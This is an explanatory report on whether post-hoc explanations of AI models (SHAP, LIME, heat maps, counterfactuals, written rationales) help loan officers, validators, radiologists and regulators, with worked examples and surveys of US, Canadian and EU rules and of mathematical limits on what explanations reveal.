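# Do Post-Hoc Explanations of AI Decisions Inform the People Accountable for Them in Finance and Healthcare?

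## What post-hoc explanations are and who is supposed to use them

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's output that a separate method produces after the model has run. Machine-learning models learn to predict from past cases, and the larger ones combine so many numbers in so many ways that nobody can follow the whole calculation. Banks use them to estimate whether a borrower will default, and hospitals use them to look for disease in images. The explanation may be a list of influential factors, a coloured map over an image, a statement of what would have changed the result, or a paragraph of reasons. Its readers include accountable persons, meaning people who must answer for a decision or for a model: clinicians, loan officers, senior managers, supervisors, and the specialists who test models before a bank relies on them.

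Suppose a bank's model estimates an applicant's risk of default at 34%. The bank lends only when the risk is below 20%, so a loan officer sends a refusal. The officer's screen lists debt and credit history as the main factors. The officer is accountable to the applicant for the refusal, while whoever approved the model is accountable to the bank's management and the bank's supervisory authority for letting it decide loans.

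Now suppose that hospital software marks part of a chest X-ray as a possible pneumothorax, air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. Lunit Insight CXR, the commercial product in *Impact of AI Assistance in Pneumothorax Detection on Chest Radiographs*, marks the suspicious area, names the abnormality, adds a heat map and gives a likelihood between 1% and 100%. A radiologist then reads the image and issues the report. *Integrating image analysis artificial intelligence with radiology reporting workflows*, a 2026 consultation draft from the UK's Royal College of Radiologists, leaves medicolegal responsibility for the reading with the radiologist whether or not AI was used. In the College's 2024 census, 69% of UK radiology departments were already using AI tools.

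Some hospital software only changes the order in which radiologists read X-rays. In LungIMPACT, a randomised trial in five English hospital trusts, AI flagged abnormal chest X-rays for early review. The median wait for a radiologist's report fell from 47 hours to 34, but patients did not get a cancer diagnosis significantly sooner, according to Clinical Services Journal's *AI-driven technology does not speed up lung cancer diagnosis*. A heat map cannot help with the X-rays that such software leaves at the back of the queue, because the radiologist has not opened them yet. Whoever put the queue into service must answer for those X-rays.

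### Ways of producing an explanation

In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, UK financial firms reported using feature importance and SHAP more than any other explanation methods (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, *Managing explanations*, Bank for International Settlements, 2025). Both are forms of feature attribution, which gives each input a number for how much it contributed to the output.

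SHAP starts with what the model would predict without any information about an applicant, then divides the difference between that value and the actual prediction among the inputs. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took the rule for dividing it from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a team's winnings among its members. SHAP adds the applicant's real inputs one at a time and records how much each one changes the prediction. Because an input's effect can depend on which others have already been added, the method repeats this for every possible order and gives each input its average change.

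For the refused applicant, let the model have only two inputs. Four runs supply everything the calculation needs.

| Debt | Credit history | Predicted default risk |
|---|---|---|
| Average applicant's | Average applicant's | 10% |
| This applicant's | Average applicant's | 22% |
| Average applicant's | This applicant's | 14% |
| This applicant's | This applicant's | 34% |

Adding debt first raises the risk by 12 points, from 10% to 22%. Adding it after credit history raises the risk by 20 points, from 14% to 34%. Debt's share is the average of the two, ½(12+20) = 16 points. Credit history raises the risk by 4 points when added first and by 12 when added after debt, so its share is ½(4+12) = 8 points. The shares sum to 24 points, the gap between 10% and 34%. Together, debt and credit history raise the risk by 8 points more than the sum of their separate effects, and the averaging splits those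 8 points equally between them.

The table shows that with average debt the applicant's risk would be 14%, not the 18% found by subtracting debt's 16 points from 34%. That is below the 20% cutoff, so the applicant would have been approved. With average history the risk would be 22%, and the applicant would still have been refused. Here the input with the larger share is also the one that would have changed the decision, but subtracting shares can predict the wrong decision. If the cutoff had been 23%, subtracting history's 8 points from 34% would have suggested a refusal at 26%, when the model would have given 22% and an approval.

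Real applications have more inputs, and 30 inputs have more than a billion combinations, so software estimates the shares from a sample of them. It also usually averages predictions over many past applicants instead of inventing one average person. Lundberg and Lee proved that, once the starting point and the treatment of missing inputs are settled, only the Shapley division meets three conditions. The shares must add up to the prediction, an absent input must get nothing, and an input's share must not fall when the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before. None of these conditions concerns whether a loan officer can use the result.

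LIME fits a simple model to the complex model's behaviour near one case. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes the method. The software breaks the case into parts that a person can recognise, such as words or patches of an image, and makes many copies with some parts missing. For figures in a loan file, it can alter the values slightly instead. It runs the complex model on every copy, then fits a weighted sum to the results, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily and keeping only a few parts. In the paper's example, a model predicts flu, and the doctor is shown that sneezing and headache support the prediction while the absence of fatigue counts against it. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that if the complex model behaves irregularly even close to the case, there may be no faithful weighted sum to find. They suggested measuring the fit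 and showing it to the reader. LIME and SHAP compare the case with different alternatives, so they can rank the same applicant's factors differently.

A heat map is a feature attribution for images. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced a method of the same name for networks that pass an image through layers of filters. Each filter produces a rough map of where its pattern occurs. The user picks a label, such as pneumothorax. The method calculates how strongly the label's score responds to each map in the last of these layers, uses the average response as that map's weight, adds up the weighted maps, and discards whatever counts against the label. A radiologist therefore sees only what raised the score. The heat map is also coarse. In the paper's example networks, it is a grid of 14 by 14 cells, which software stretches over the image. On a chest film 35 centimetres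 wide, one cell would be about 2.5 centimetres across.

A location also doesn't show what the model did with that part of the image. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) includes two heat maps for one photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. A radiologist can check whether there is air at the coloured spot, but can't tell from the map whether the model responded to the air or to something else in the same cell.

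A counterfactual explanation states a small change to the inputs that would have changed the outcome. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, gave the example of an applicant who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 and would have got it on £45,000. Software finds such an explanation by searching for a case that is as close as possible to the real one but falls on the other side of the cutoff. There may be several, and the nearest is not always the most useful, because some facts about a person cannot change. The explanation also describes only the model, so it does not show that a higher income would make this borrower more likely to repay. Wachter and colleagues wanted to help the applicant understand the decision, have grounds for contesting it, and learn what to change next time. None of these aims quite matches what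 a bank's staff need when they have to defend the model.

Written rationales are reasons that a language model generates in ordinary language. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes systems that answer and then explain, systems that write an explanation and then answer from it, and systems that learn to produce both together. Only the first kind is post-hoc in the sense that the explanation comes after the answer. But text that comes before an answer need not have produced it. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Afolabi and colleagues deleted single steps from a model's reasoning on medical questions and counted a step as causal if the answer changed. Around ten percent of the steps were causal by this test, and deletions improved answers about as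 often as they harmed them. Deleting one step at a time misses steps that back each other up, so more of the text may matter than that figure suggests. A clinician reading the rationale still cannot tell which steps affected the answer.

### Models that need no second method

Some models are simple enough to read. A decision tree is a chain of if-then rules, and a short scorecard adds points for each fact about the applicant. Lundberg and Lee wrote that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. A loan officer with a readable scorecard can trace a refusal line by line, without relying on a separate explanation that could misdescribe the calculation. But Ribeiro and colleagues pointed out that nobody can take in a weighted sum with hundreds or thousands of terms, even when every weight is visible.

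Rudin argues for readable models on the grounds that every post-hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere. A perfectly faithful explanation would be the same as the original model, and then nobody would need the original. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, a reader cannot tell whether a given case belongs to the other 10%. An explanation can also match the model's outputs and still misdescribe how the model reaches them. Suppose a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal record and does not use race. Because race correlates with both in the data, a simple imitation that does use race could match the model's predictions well, and a judge who read it would wrongly conclude that the model uses race.

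The usual reply is that complex models predict better, and Lundberg and Lee developed SHAP for that reason. Rudin disputes this for data that come as a table of meaningful quantities. In her work on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. She grants that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision, but holds that models there can be made somewhat readable too. If she is right, the bank in the opening example probably has an alternative to explaining its model after the fact, because a loan file is a table of that kind. The hospital's choice is harder. For both, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, caution that somebody has to check any claim that a model is readable by design.

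### Who answers for what

The people who answer for these systems do four kinds of work, and the same explanation rarely suits all of them.

| Task | Lending | Healthcare |
|---|---|---|
| Decide a case | Loan officer | Radiologist or other clinician |
| Approve a model | Validator and senior manager | Governance group that includes a clinician |
| Inspect a firm or product | Financial supervisor | Medical device regulator |
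| Answer a complaint | Loan officer or complaints staff | Clinician and the hospital's incident reviewers |

A loan officer needs to know what drove one result and whether there is reason to override the model's recommendation. A validator, who is independent of the model's developers, has to judge whether the model is fit for use across all applicants, and one applicant's list of factors is weak evidence of that. Explanations of many cases together can be stronger evidence. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that sorted messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on test data. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either topic. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The explanations exposed a fault that a validator would want to catch and that could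 not be seen from the accuracy figure.

Senior managers do not run such tests but are accountable for them. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed guidelines from five countries on model risk management, the procedures by which a bank documents, tests, approves and monitors its models. Under many of these guidelines, the board and senior management should understand the models well enough to challenge them. This is difficult when a vendor supplies the model. In the 2024 UK survey, half the firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, because third parties had supplied it. The supervisor has to judge, largely from the firm's own documents and tests, whether the firm has its models under control.

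Customers who complain need a different kind of explanation. International guidance for insurance supervisors, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues quote, gives a model sentence based on SHAP, stating that the premium depended 40% on driving history, 30% on vehicle type and 20% on location. A customer learns from this which factors counted, but not what to do about them. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues think a counterfactual may serve laypeople better, such as a statement that the mortgage would have been approved with 15% less debt. How much of this a lender must legally provide varies by country.

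The main statement of duties in American radiology is the American College of Radiology's *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. The College's council approved it at its 2026 annual meeting, according to The ICE Community. It is guidance and does not set a legal standard of care. Under it, physicians should understand how a model works, what input it takes, how to interpret its output, and how image quality, patient characteristics and disease frequency affect its performance. A governance group chooses models, tests them on local data, monitors them and retires them. Almost all of this concerns the model in general. Explainability appears only in a list of extra information that manufacturers are "encouraged" to provide, so a radiologist could follow all of the guidance without seeing an explanation of any individual result.

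The British guidance has a similar emphasis. In *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), the Royal College of Radiologists tells departments to put a named person in charge of monitoring, to train staff in when to question or override the software, and to report adverse incidents to the medicines and devices regulator. It also wants departments to track how often the software and the radiologists disagree. A heat map might help a radiologist decide when to override the software, but the monitoring itself relies on counting errors.

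### Four tests of an explanation

How useful an explanation is to these people depends on whether it is faithful, whether its reader understands it, whether it improves decisions, and whether it helps to hold someone to account. Writers on the subject often conflate these four criteria.

Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the model computed. Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation seems to its reader. They treat a plausible but unfaithful explanation as possibly the worst case, since the reader acts on it with confidence. People cannot judge faithfulness by reading the explanation, because anyone who knew how the model reached its output would not need one. Researchers have to experiment on the model, for example by deleting the words that the explanation marks as important and seeing whether the output changes. Faithfulness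 is also a matter of degree, so a method may be faithful enough for one task and not for another. A correct output does not show that an explanation is faithful, because a model can reach the right answer for the wrong reason. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) gives the example of a medical student who has memorised that elderly patients with sudden confusion usually have delirium. The student does well in examinations but will miss a diagnosis that depends on a subtle sign in the heart tracing.

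Understanding depends on whether the reader interprets the explanation correctly. Someone who finds an explanation clear may still misinterpret it, so a stricter check is to ask people to predict the model's output from the input and the explanation alone. The SHAP figures for the refused applicant are calculated exactly, but an officer who reads "history: 8 points" as "8 points lower with average history" has still misunderstood them.

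To find out whether explanations improve decisions, researchers compare people who have the model's output and an explanation with people who have only the output. The comparison has to include cases where the model is wrong. An explanation that makes a radiologist more likely to agree with the software will look helpful on films the software reads correctly, but it will cause overreliance (following the model's advice when it is wrong) on films it misreads. A good explanation would increase agreement when the model is right and reduce it when the model is wrong.

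Questions of accountability arise after the decision, when an applicant complains, a supervisor visits or a patient is harmed. The explanation then has to help someone who was not there work out why the decision was made and whether the fault lay with the model, the person who followed it or the people who approved it. Sun measures the quality of an explanation by its faithfulness, plausibility and utility, but good scores on all three would not show whether an investigator could use the record.

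Jacovi and Goldberg invented a case in which an explanation improves decisions but is entirely unfaithful to how the system works. A system classifies texts and highlights the words that supposedly mattered. When its output is correct, it highlights random meaningful words, and when its output is wrong, it highlights random punctuation marks. Users soon find the sensible-looking highlights more convincing, so they trust the system at the right moments and make better decisions than they would without it. By design, though, the highlights have no connection to how the system classified the text, so they would not help an investigator find the cause of an error.

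## What laws and supervisors expect explanations to do

Since the 1970s, well before banks used machine learning, American lenders have had to tell applicants why they were refused. Later rules cover explanations for other people. Bank supervisors want a bank's own specialists to understand its models, and European law gives customers a right to information about automated decisions. Under American law, the legal status of medical software can depend on whether a clinician can check its recommendations.

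### Reasons for refusing credit

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) forbids American lenders to discriminate on grounds such as race, sex and age. It also requires a lender that refuses an application, closes an account or worsens its terms to give the customer specific reasons in an adverse action notice. Regulation B, which implements the Act, gives the lender 30 days from a complete application to send the notice. The lender can state the reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. It may not simply write that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

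According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's guidance document *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), Congress had two purposes in requiring lenders to explain their decisions. The first was to make it harder for lenders to discriminate, since they know they must give reasons. The second was to help applicants, who can use those reasons to try to improve their credit or to correct a lender that relied on wrong information.

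The CFPB's official commentary on the regulation, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires that the reasons "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored" and include every factor that was a principal reason. The lender must name the real factor even when its link to creditworthiness is obscure, as with the age of the applicant's car. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the residence was too short. A notice can therefore be legally accurate and complete even if the applicant can't learn from it which way a factor counted or how much of a change would have mattered.

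The commentary also describes two ways to pick the reasons when a lender uses a scoring system. The lender can look for the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average, either of applicants who only just passed or of all applicants. The two methods can produce different reasons for the same refusal. Suppose a scorecard has a pass mark of 100.

| Factor | This applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
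|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | 25 | 40 | 35 |
| Credit history | 40 | 42 | 60 |
| Length of residence | 15 | 20 | 22 |
| Total | 80 | 102 | 117 |

Compared with people who just passed, this applicant's largest shortfall is on debt, at 15 points, and the shortfall on credit history is only 2. Compared with all applicants, the largest shortfall is on credit history, at 20 points, and the shortfall on debt is 10. A lender could list all three factors, but a lender whose model uses dozens has to leave most of them out, and the choice of comparison group then affects which ones the applicant hears about. Neither comparison shows what the applicant would have needed for approval. If the applicant's score for debt rose to 40 points, the total would still be only 95.

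SHAP requires the same choice of starting point. On a scorecard that adds up points, SHAP gives exactly the shortfalls in the table. Credit history comes first if SHAP starts from the average of all applicants, and debt comes first if it starts from the average of those who just passed. Models whose inputs interact are harder to explain because they have no separate score for each factor to compare with an average, so the lender first has to choose how to divide the result among the factors. The commentary allows any method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of the two it describes, but it was written for models that score each factor separately, and it doesn't explain how to judge similarity for models that don't.

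In Circular 2022-03, the CFPB took the position that lenders may not use a complex algorithm if it leaves them unable to give specific and accurate reasons, and that failing to understand their own model is no defence. In an endnote, the CFPB wrote that post-hoc explanations only approximate the model, so lenders must be able to validate the accuracy of the approximation, which in effect means testing its faithfulness. It added that this may be impossible with less interpretable models.

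Regulation B includes sample forms that list common reasons for refusing credit, and some lenders were ticking the closest one. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) states that the closest reason does not satisfy the law if it is not the real one. If an algorithm refuses someone because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably fall short, even if the lender treats profession as a guide to future income. A lender that cuts a credit limit because of where a customer shops would probably have to disclose something like the type of shop, since "purchasing history" is too broad. An explanation method that groups many inputs under one friendly label could also produce reasons that are too broad.

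On 12 May 2025 the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents, including both circulars, in *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). It said that it now wanted to issue guidance only where that was necessary and reduced compliance costs, that it was scaling back its own enforcement, and that it did not think lenders had relied on the documents in a way that justified keeping them. It did not specifically criticize either lending circular, and it described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final". The circulars had never been binding in themselves. The statute, the regulation and the commentary still require lenders to give accurate reasons, and state attorneys general and other federal agencies can also enforce federal consumer finance law. But lenders no longer have an official statement that this duty extends to checking a post-hoc method against the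 model.

The 2026 changes to Regulation B left adverse action notices untouched, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, by the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy organisation. The CFPB's rule, issued on 22 April and effective from 21 July, removed liability under the regulation for practices that are neutral on their face but fall more heavily on a protected group. Under the new text, a neutral factor breaches the regulation only if the lender designed or applied it as a stand-in for a protected characteristic, intending to favour or disfavour people on that basis. That makes a notice less useful for detecting discrimination, since a list of factors is poor evidence of what a lender intended. State laws and the Fair Housing Act may still cover unequal effects, as the law firm Cooley points out in *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes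 to Regulation B*. The National Fair Housing Alliance has asked a federal court to vacate the rule.

A separate rule of 1 May 2026 reduced the data that lenders must report on small-business loans. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, lenders no longer have to report their reasons for denial. Business applicants keep their rights to notice, but supervisors will not get a dataset for comparing reasons across lenders.

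### What validators must be able to show

Adverse action notices go to customers, while guidance on model risk management concerns people inside the bank. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other US banking agencies replaced the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, with the looser *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. The agencies expect the new guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

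SR 26-2 keeps the idea of "effective challenge", which means that objective experts should analyse a model critically and have enough expertise, independence and standing in the bank to get it changed. They should also judge whether the model is conceptually sound, that is, whether its design, assumptions and data make sense for its purpose. Validators can examine the underlying theory of some models, but the agencies suggest that "interpretability measures" or a comparison with other models may be more practical for others. This is the only role the guidance gives to explanations of the kind described here. It names no method and sets no standard of faithfulness, and a validator could choose the comparison instead. Validators are also supposed to compare the model's outputs with what later happened, such as a credit model's predicted defaults with actual ones, and they can do this without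 any explanation.

The same principles apply to vendor models, although the agencies acknowledge that a vendor may withhold its code, data or methodology. A bank should still understand the product's design and performance. A validator without the withheld material may have to rely more on post-hoc methods, because many of them require only running the model and observing its output.

SR 26-2 is limited as a source of duties in two ways. First, the agencies wrote that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism", though a footnote adds that they may still act when poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to unsafe practices. Inaccurate adverse action notices could be such a violation, so a validator still has a legal reason to care about the explanation method, even though the guidance cannot compel one. Second, the guidance excludes generative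 and agentic AI, which the agencies consider new and fast-changing, and leaves banks to choose suitable controls through their general risk management. If a bank used a language model to write the reasons for a refusal, SR 26-2 would cover only the credit model, but Regulation B would still require the resulting notice to be accurate.

In a companion bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, also cancelled its 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models. The bulletin announced that the agencies would soon ask for information about how banks use AI, including generative AI.

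Canada is moving towards more explicit expectations. OSFI's *Guideline E-23*, from the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, takes effect on 1 May 2027 and applies to all federally regulated financial institutions, in proportion to their size and risk. It covers AI and machine learning in general, with no exclusion for generative models. Explainability comes up at almost every stage of a model's life:

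- Before building the model, its owner should consider how much transparency and explainability the intended use requires, and whether a "black box" needs other controls.
- Development standards should include explainability requirements, which can vary with the model's purpose, its autonomy, the applicable regulation and the effect on customers.
- An independent reviewer may evaluate whether the explainability suits the intended use, and confirm that outputs are "appropriately explainable".
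- Before deployment, the institution should review the requirements again and communicate the explanatory outputs to the appropriate stakeholders.

OSFI added these provisions because institutions had asked for more guidance on the subject during consultation. They go further than SR 26-2 because they require someone to decide in advance who needs an explanation and how good it must be. For example, a Canadian bank could decide that its loan officers need to know which facts to verify before refusing a loan, and its reviewer could then judge the explanation against that need. But OSFI lets each institution decide what to require. A bank that sets a low standard, such as displaying three factors on a screen, could meet it without learning whether anyone uses them.

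### European rights for customers

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right under Article 22 not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One exception is for decisions necessary for a contract, but a company relying on it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

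In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 if a lender draws strongly on it. A loan officer's signature therefore does not necessarily take a decision outside Article 22, and the duty to explain can then fall on the agency. Advocate General Pikamäe, who advised the Court in that case, thought meaningful information should include an explanation of the method and "the reasons for a certain result", as quoted by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society.

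The Court ruled on the content of the explanation in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy enough. She asked how the assessment had reached that result. The Court held that the company must explain, in a concise and intelligible form, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because a customer could not understand either. The Court suggested that the company might instead tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

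That is close to the counterfactual explanation proposed by Wachter and colleagues, and it is more than an American notice has to contain. "Length of residence" would satisfy Regulation B if residence was the true reason, but it would hardly tell an Austrian customer how different her data would have needed to be. The Court tied its standard to Article 22, reasoning that a customer needs to understand the decision to express a view on it and contest it. Companies cannot refuse outright by claiming trade secrets. If they think an explanation would reveal one, they must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's. The phrase "actually applied" implies that an explanation must accurately describe the model, but the judgment leaves open how a customer who sees only her own result could know that the counterfactual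 is correct.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including assessing a person's creditworthiness. Medical software usually counts as high-risk instead because EU device law already requires it to have outside certification.

In the European Commission's consolidated text, *Article 13* requires the provider of such a system to make it transparent enough for the deployer, here the bank or hospital using it, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must supply instructions covering the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and limitations. The instructions must also include information that helps explain an output, but only "where applicable", so a provider could argue that its product has no feature for explaining outputs and document its accuracy instead.

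*Article 14* requires the provider to design the system so that the people who oversee it, such as a radiologist or a loan officer, can understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override that output. They must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on such systems, known as automation bias. An on-screen warning might meet this requirement even if it made no one less likely to follow a wrong recommendation.

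Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives a person affected by a decision the right to obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this right does not require the decision to be fully automated, so a refused borrower could invoke it even if a loan officer weighed the model's score with other evidence. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, and only to uses listed in Annex III. A patient whose X-ray was processed by diagnostic software would therefore normally have no claim, although the annex does include some medical uses, such as emergency triage.

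Most of these duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products such as medical devices. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the reasons were late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. A system already on the market before its date does not have to comply until its design changes significantly. A hospital could therefore keep using an X-ray product put on the market in 2027 without the documentation that Article 13 requires, even long after 2028.

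On its face, Article 86 has applied since August 2026, because it is not among the postponed provisions in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, which sets out the amended timetable. But it gives rights only against high-risk systems, and the article that classifies systems as high-risk is postponed. A bank could argue that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027, and an applicant could answer that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III. Until a court or the Commission settles this, applicants can rely more safely on the GDPR.

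### What clinicians must be able to review

In American medicine, whether software needs approval can depend partly on whether it explains its recommendations. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that supports clinical decisions is not a medical device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings. It must work from medical information, such as a patient's record or published guidelines. It must support a health professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. And it must let the professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that no one is meant to rely primarily on them.

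If software meets all four, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not regulate it. In its guidance on these conditions, issued in 2022 and revised in January 2026, the FDA recommends that developers describe the intended users and patients, the inputs, the logic of the algorithm in plain language, the data behind it and the results of clinical testing. It also recommends showing the clinician the relevant facts about the individual patient, including anything missing or unusual. Software for urgent decisions generally remains a device because the clinician has no time to review the basis of a recommendation. The FDA had earlier expected software to offer a list of options, but in the 2026 revision it said it would not enforce device requirements against software that offers a single recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets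 the conditions.

A clinician can realistically review a drug-dosing tool's recommendation independently if the tool applies a published guideline, by looking up the guideline and checking the patient's kidney function. A list of influential factors does not provide the same basis for reviewing a machine-learning model that predicts sepsis from hundreds of entries in the record. The clinician can confirm that the patient's heart rate is high, but not that the model was right to give it so much weight. The legal condition also depends on what the developer intends, not on what clinicians do, so software could meet it even if busy staff follow every recommendation.

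The condition does not exempt software that reads chest X-rays. Such software is a device because it analyses images, no matter how well a heat map or other explanation accounts for its output.

A separate 2024 rule from the US health department covers predictive tools inside electronic health records. It gave developers of certified record systems until the start of 2025 to provide users with 31 items of information about each predictive tool they supplied, including its purpose, training data, unsuitable uses, tests of accuracy and fairness, and plans for updates. Like the American College of Radiology's guidance, this information describes the model in general. It would help a hospital committee choose between products, but it would not tell a doctor why one patient had a high score. In December 2025 the department proposed removing the requirement as part of a wider effort to reduce the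 burden on developers. If it does, hospitals would have to get the same information from vendors themselves, by contract if necessary.

### Who has to test whether an explanation works

All these rules assume that the recipient can use the explanation to correct an error, contest a refusal, challenge a model or reject a bad recommendation. Very few require anyone to check whether recipients can do this.

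Regulation B requires lenders to give accurate reasons, but not to check whether applicants understand them or could act on them. Under SR 26-2, supervisors expect banks to test their models, and interpretability measures are one of the tools for doing so. The guidance doesn't tell validators to test those measures, so an unfaithful explanation could reassure the person responsible for finding faults. OSFI comes closer to having explanations checked, because a reviewer may confirm that outputs are "appropriately explainable". But the reviewer is a specialist, and may think an explanation is clear when a loan officer would misread it.

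The AI Act will oblige providers to test high-risk systems against measures they define in advance. Those measures could include how often users interpret the output correctly, but the Act does not require this. The European consumer organisation BEUC sees a similar gap for customers. In *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), it asks the EU for guidelines to make explanations "meaningful, actionable, and linked to enforcement and redress mechanisms".

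The FDA's rules for devices set the strictest tests. For some kinds of software that help radiologists detect or diagnose disease, the manufacturer must show that radiologists perform better with the product than without it. This tests the decisions of the professionals who will use the software, but it covers the product as a whole. The rules do not require a comparison with the software's heat map switched off, so a study can show that the software helps without showing that the heat map contributes anything.

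## Mathematical results on how much an explanation can tell its reader

A refused applicant may want to know what the model would predict if their debt were smaller, and a validator may want to know what it will predict for next month's applicants. The explanation covers only one case, so both have to infer from it what the model would predict in others. Several groups of researchers have proved when such inferences are sound. Most of their results hold even if the software computes the explanation perfectly and the reader interprets it correctly.

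### What an explanation rules out

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, start with the reader's background knowledge, which they represent as a set F of functions that the model might be. A reader might know, for instance, that the model is a decision tree. When the reader learns that the model f gave applicant x₀ a default risk of 34%, only the functions with that output for that applicant remain:

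F₁ = {g ∈ F : g(x₀) = f(x₀)}

The explanation E then removes the functions that would have received a different explanation:

F₂ = {g ∈ F₁ : E(g, x₀) = E(f, x₀)}

Removing a few functions may still leave the reader no wiser about other people. Günther and colleagues therefore draw a random sample S of other cases and consider every pattern of predictions that the remaining functions could produce on it. If F₁(S) and F₂(S) are the patterns possible before and after the explanation, the explanation is informative when, for large enough samples,

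Pr[F₂(S) ⊊ F₁(S)] > 0

The explanation must have some chance of excluding a pattern that was possible before. This requirement is weak, because an explanation meets it even if it restricts the predictions only in a tiny region around the applicant.

A gradient explanation gives the rate at which a model's output changes with each input. For example, a model whose only input is debt might predict a 34% risk at £20,000, and the explanation might be that risk rises at that point by 1 percentage point per £1,000. A reader who knows that the model is a straight line can work out every other prediction, such as 24% at £10,000.

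A reader who knows only that the model is differentiable, meaning that its curve has a slope everywhere, learns nothing from the explanation about the predictions for other customers in the sample. There is a gap between £20,000 and the nearest of those customers. Any differentiable curve that passes through 34% at £20,000 can be bent inside that gap to give it a slope of 1 point per £1,000 at £20,000. The new curve fits the explanation and leaves the other customers' predictions unchanged, so the explanation is compatible with any pattern of those predictions.

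A limit on the curve's steepness does not help, because the bend can be as small as necessary. The reader also needs a limit on how fast the slope can change: ‖∇f(x) − ∇f(y)‖ ≤ β‖x − y‖ for some known β. Suppose the slope, measured in percentage points of risk per £1,000, can change by at most 0.1 for each £1,000 change in debt. Then the risk at £18,000 must lie between 31.8% and 32.2%. At £5,000, the explanation narrows the risk only to between 7.75% and 30.25%, so the applicant still couldn't tell whether repaying £15,000 would bring it under the bank's 20% cutoff.

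Günther and colleagues prove similar results for other kinds of explanation, including anchors, which are rules such as "debt above £15,000 and less than two years at this address usually means refusal".

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the reader knows |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function | That slopes are limited and change at a limited rate |
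| Counterfactual, not guaranteed nearest | Any differentiable function, or a tree of any depth | A limit on the tree's depth, or a limit on steepness plus the model's score for the counterfactual |
| SHAP | A tree of any depth | A limit on the tree's depth |
| Anchor with exceptions | A tree of any depth | A limit on the tree's depth |

An ordinary counterfactual shows the reader the model's decision for one additional input. Even if an applicant would have been approved with an income of £45,000, a sufficiently complex model could still refuse the same person at £46,000. The reader learns more if the counterfactual is guaranteed to be the nearest one, because everyone closer to the applicant must then be refused too. That guarantee makes a counterfactual informative even for an arbitrary differentiable function. But Günther and colleagues point out that practical software searches for a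 close case without proving that it is the closest. Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026), in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, show that such explanations are often computationally hard to find and, under certain assumptions, hard even to approximate.

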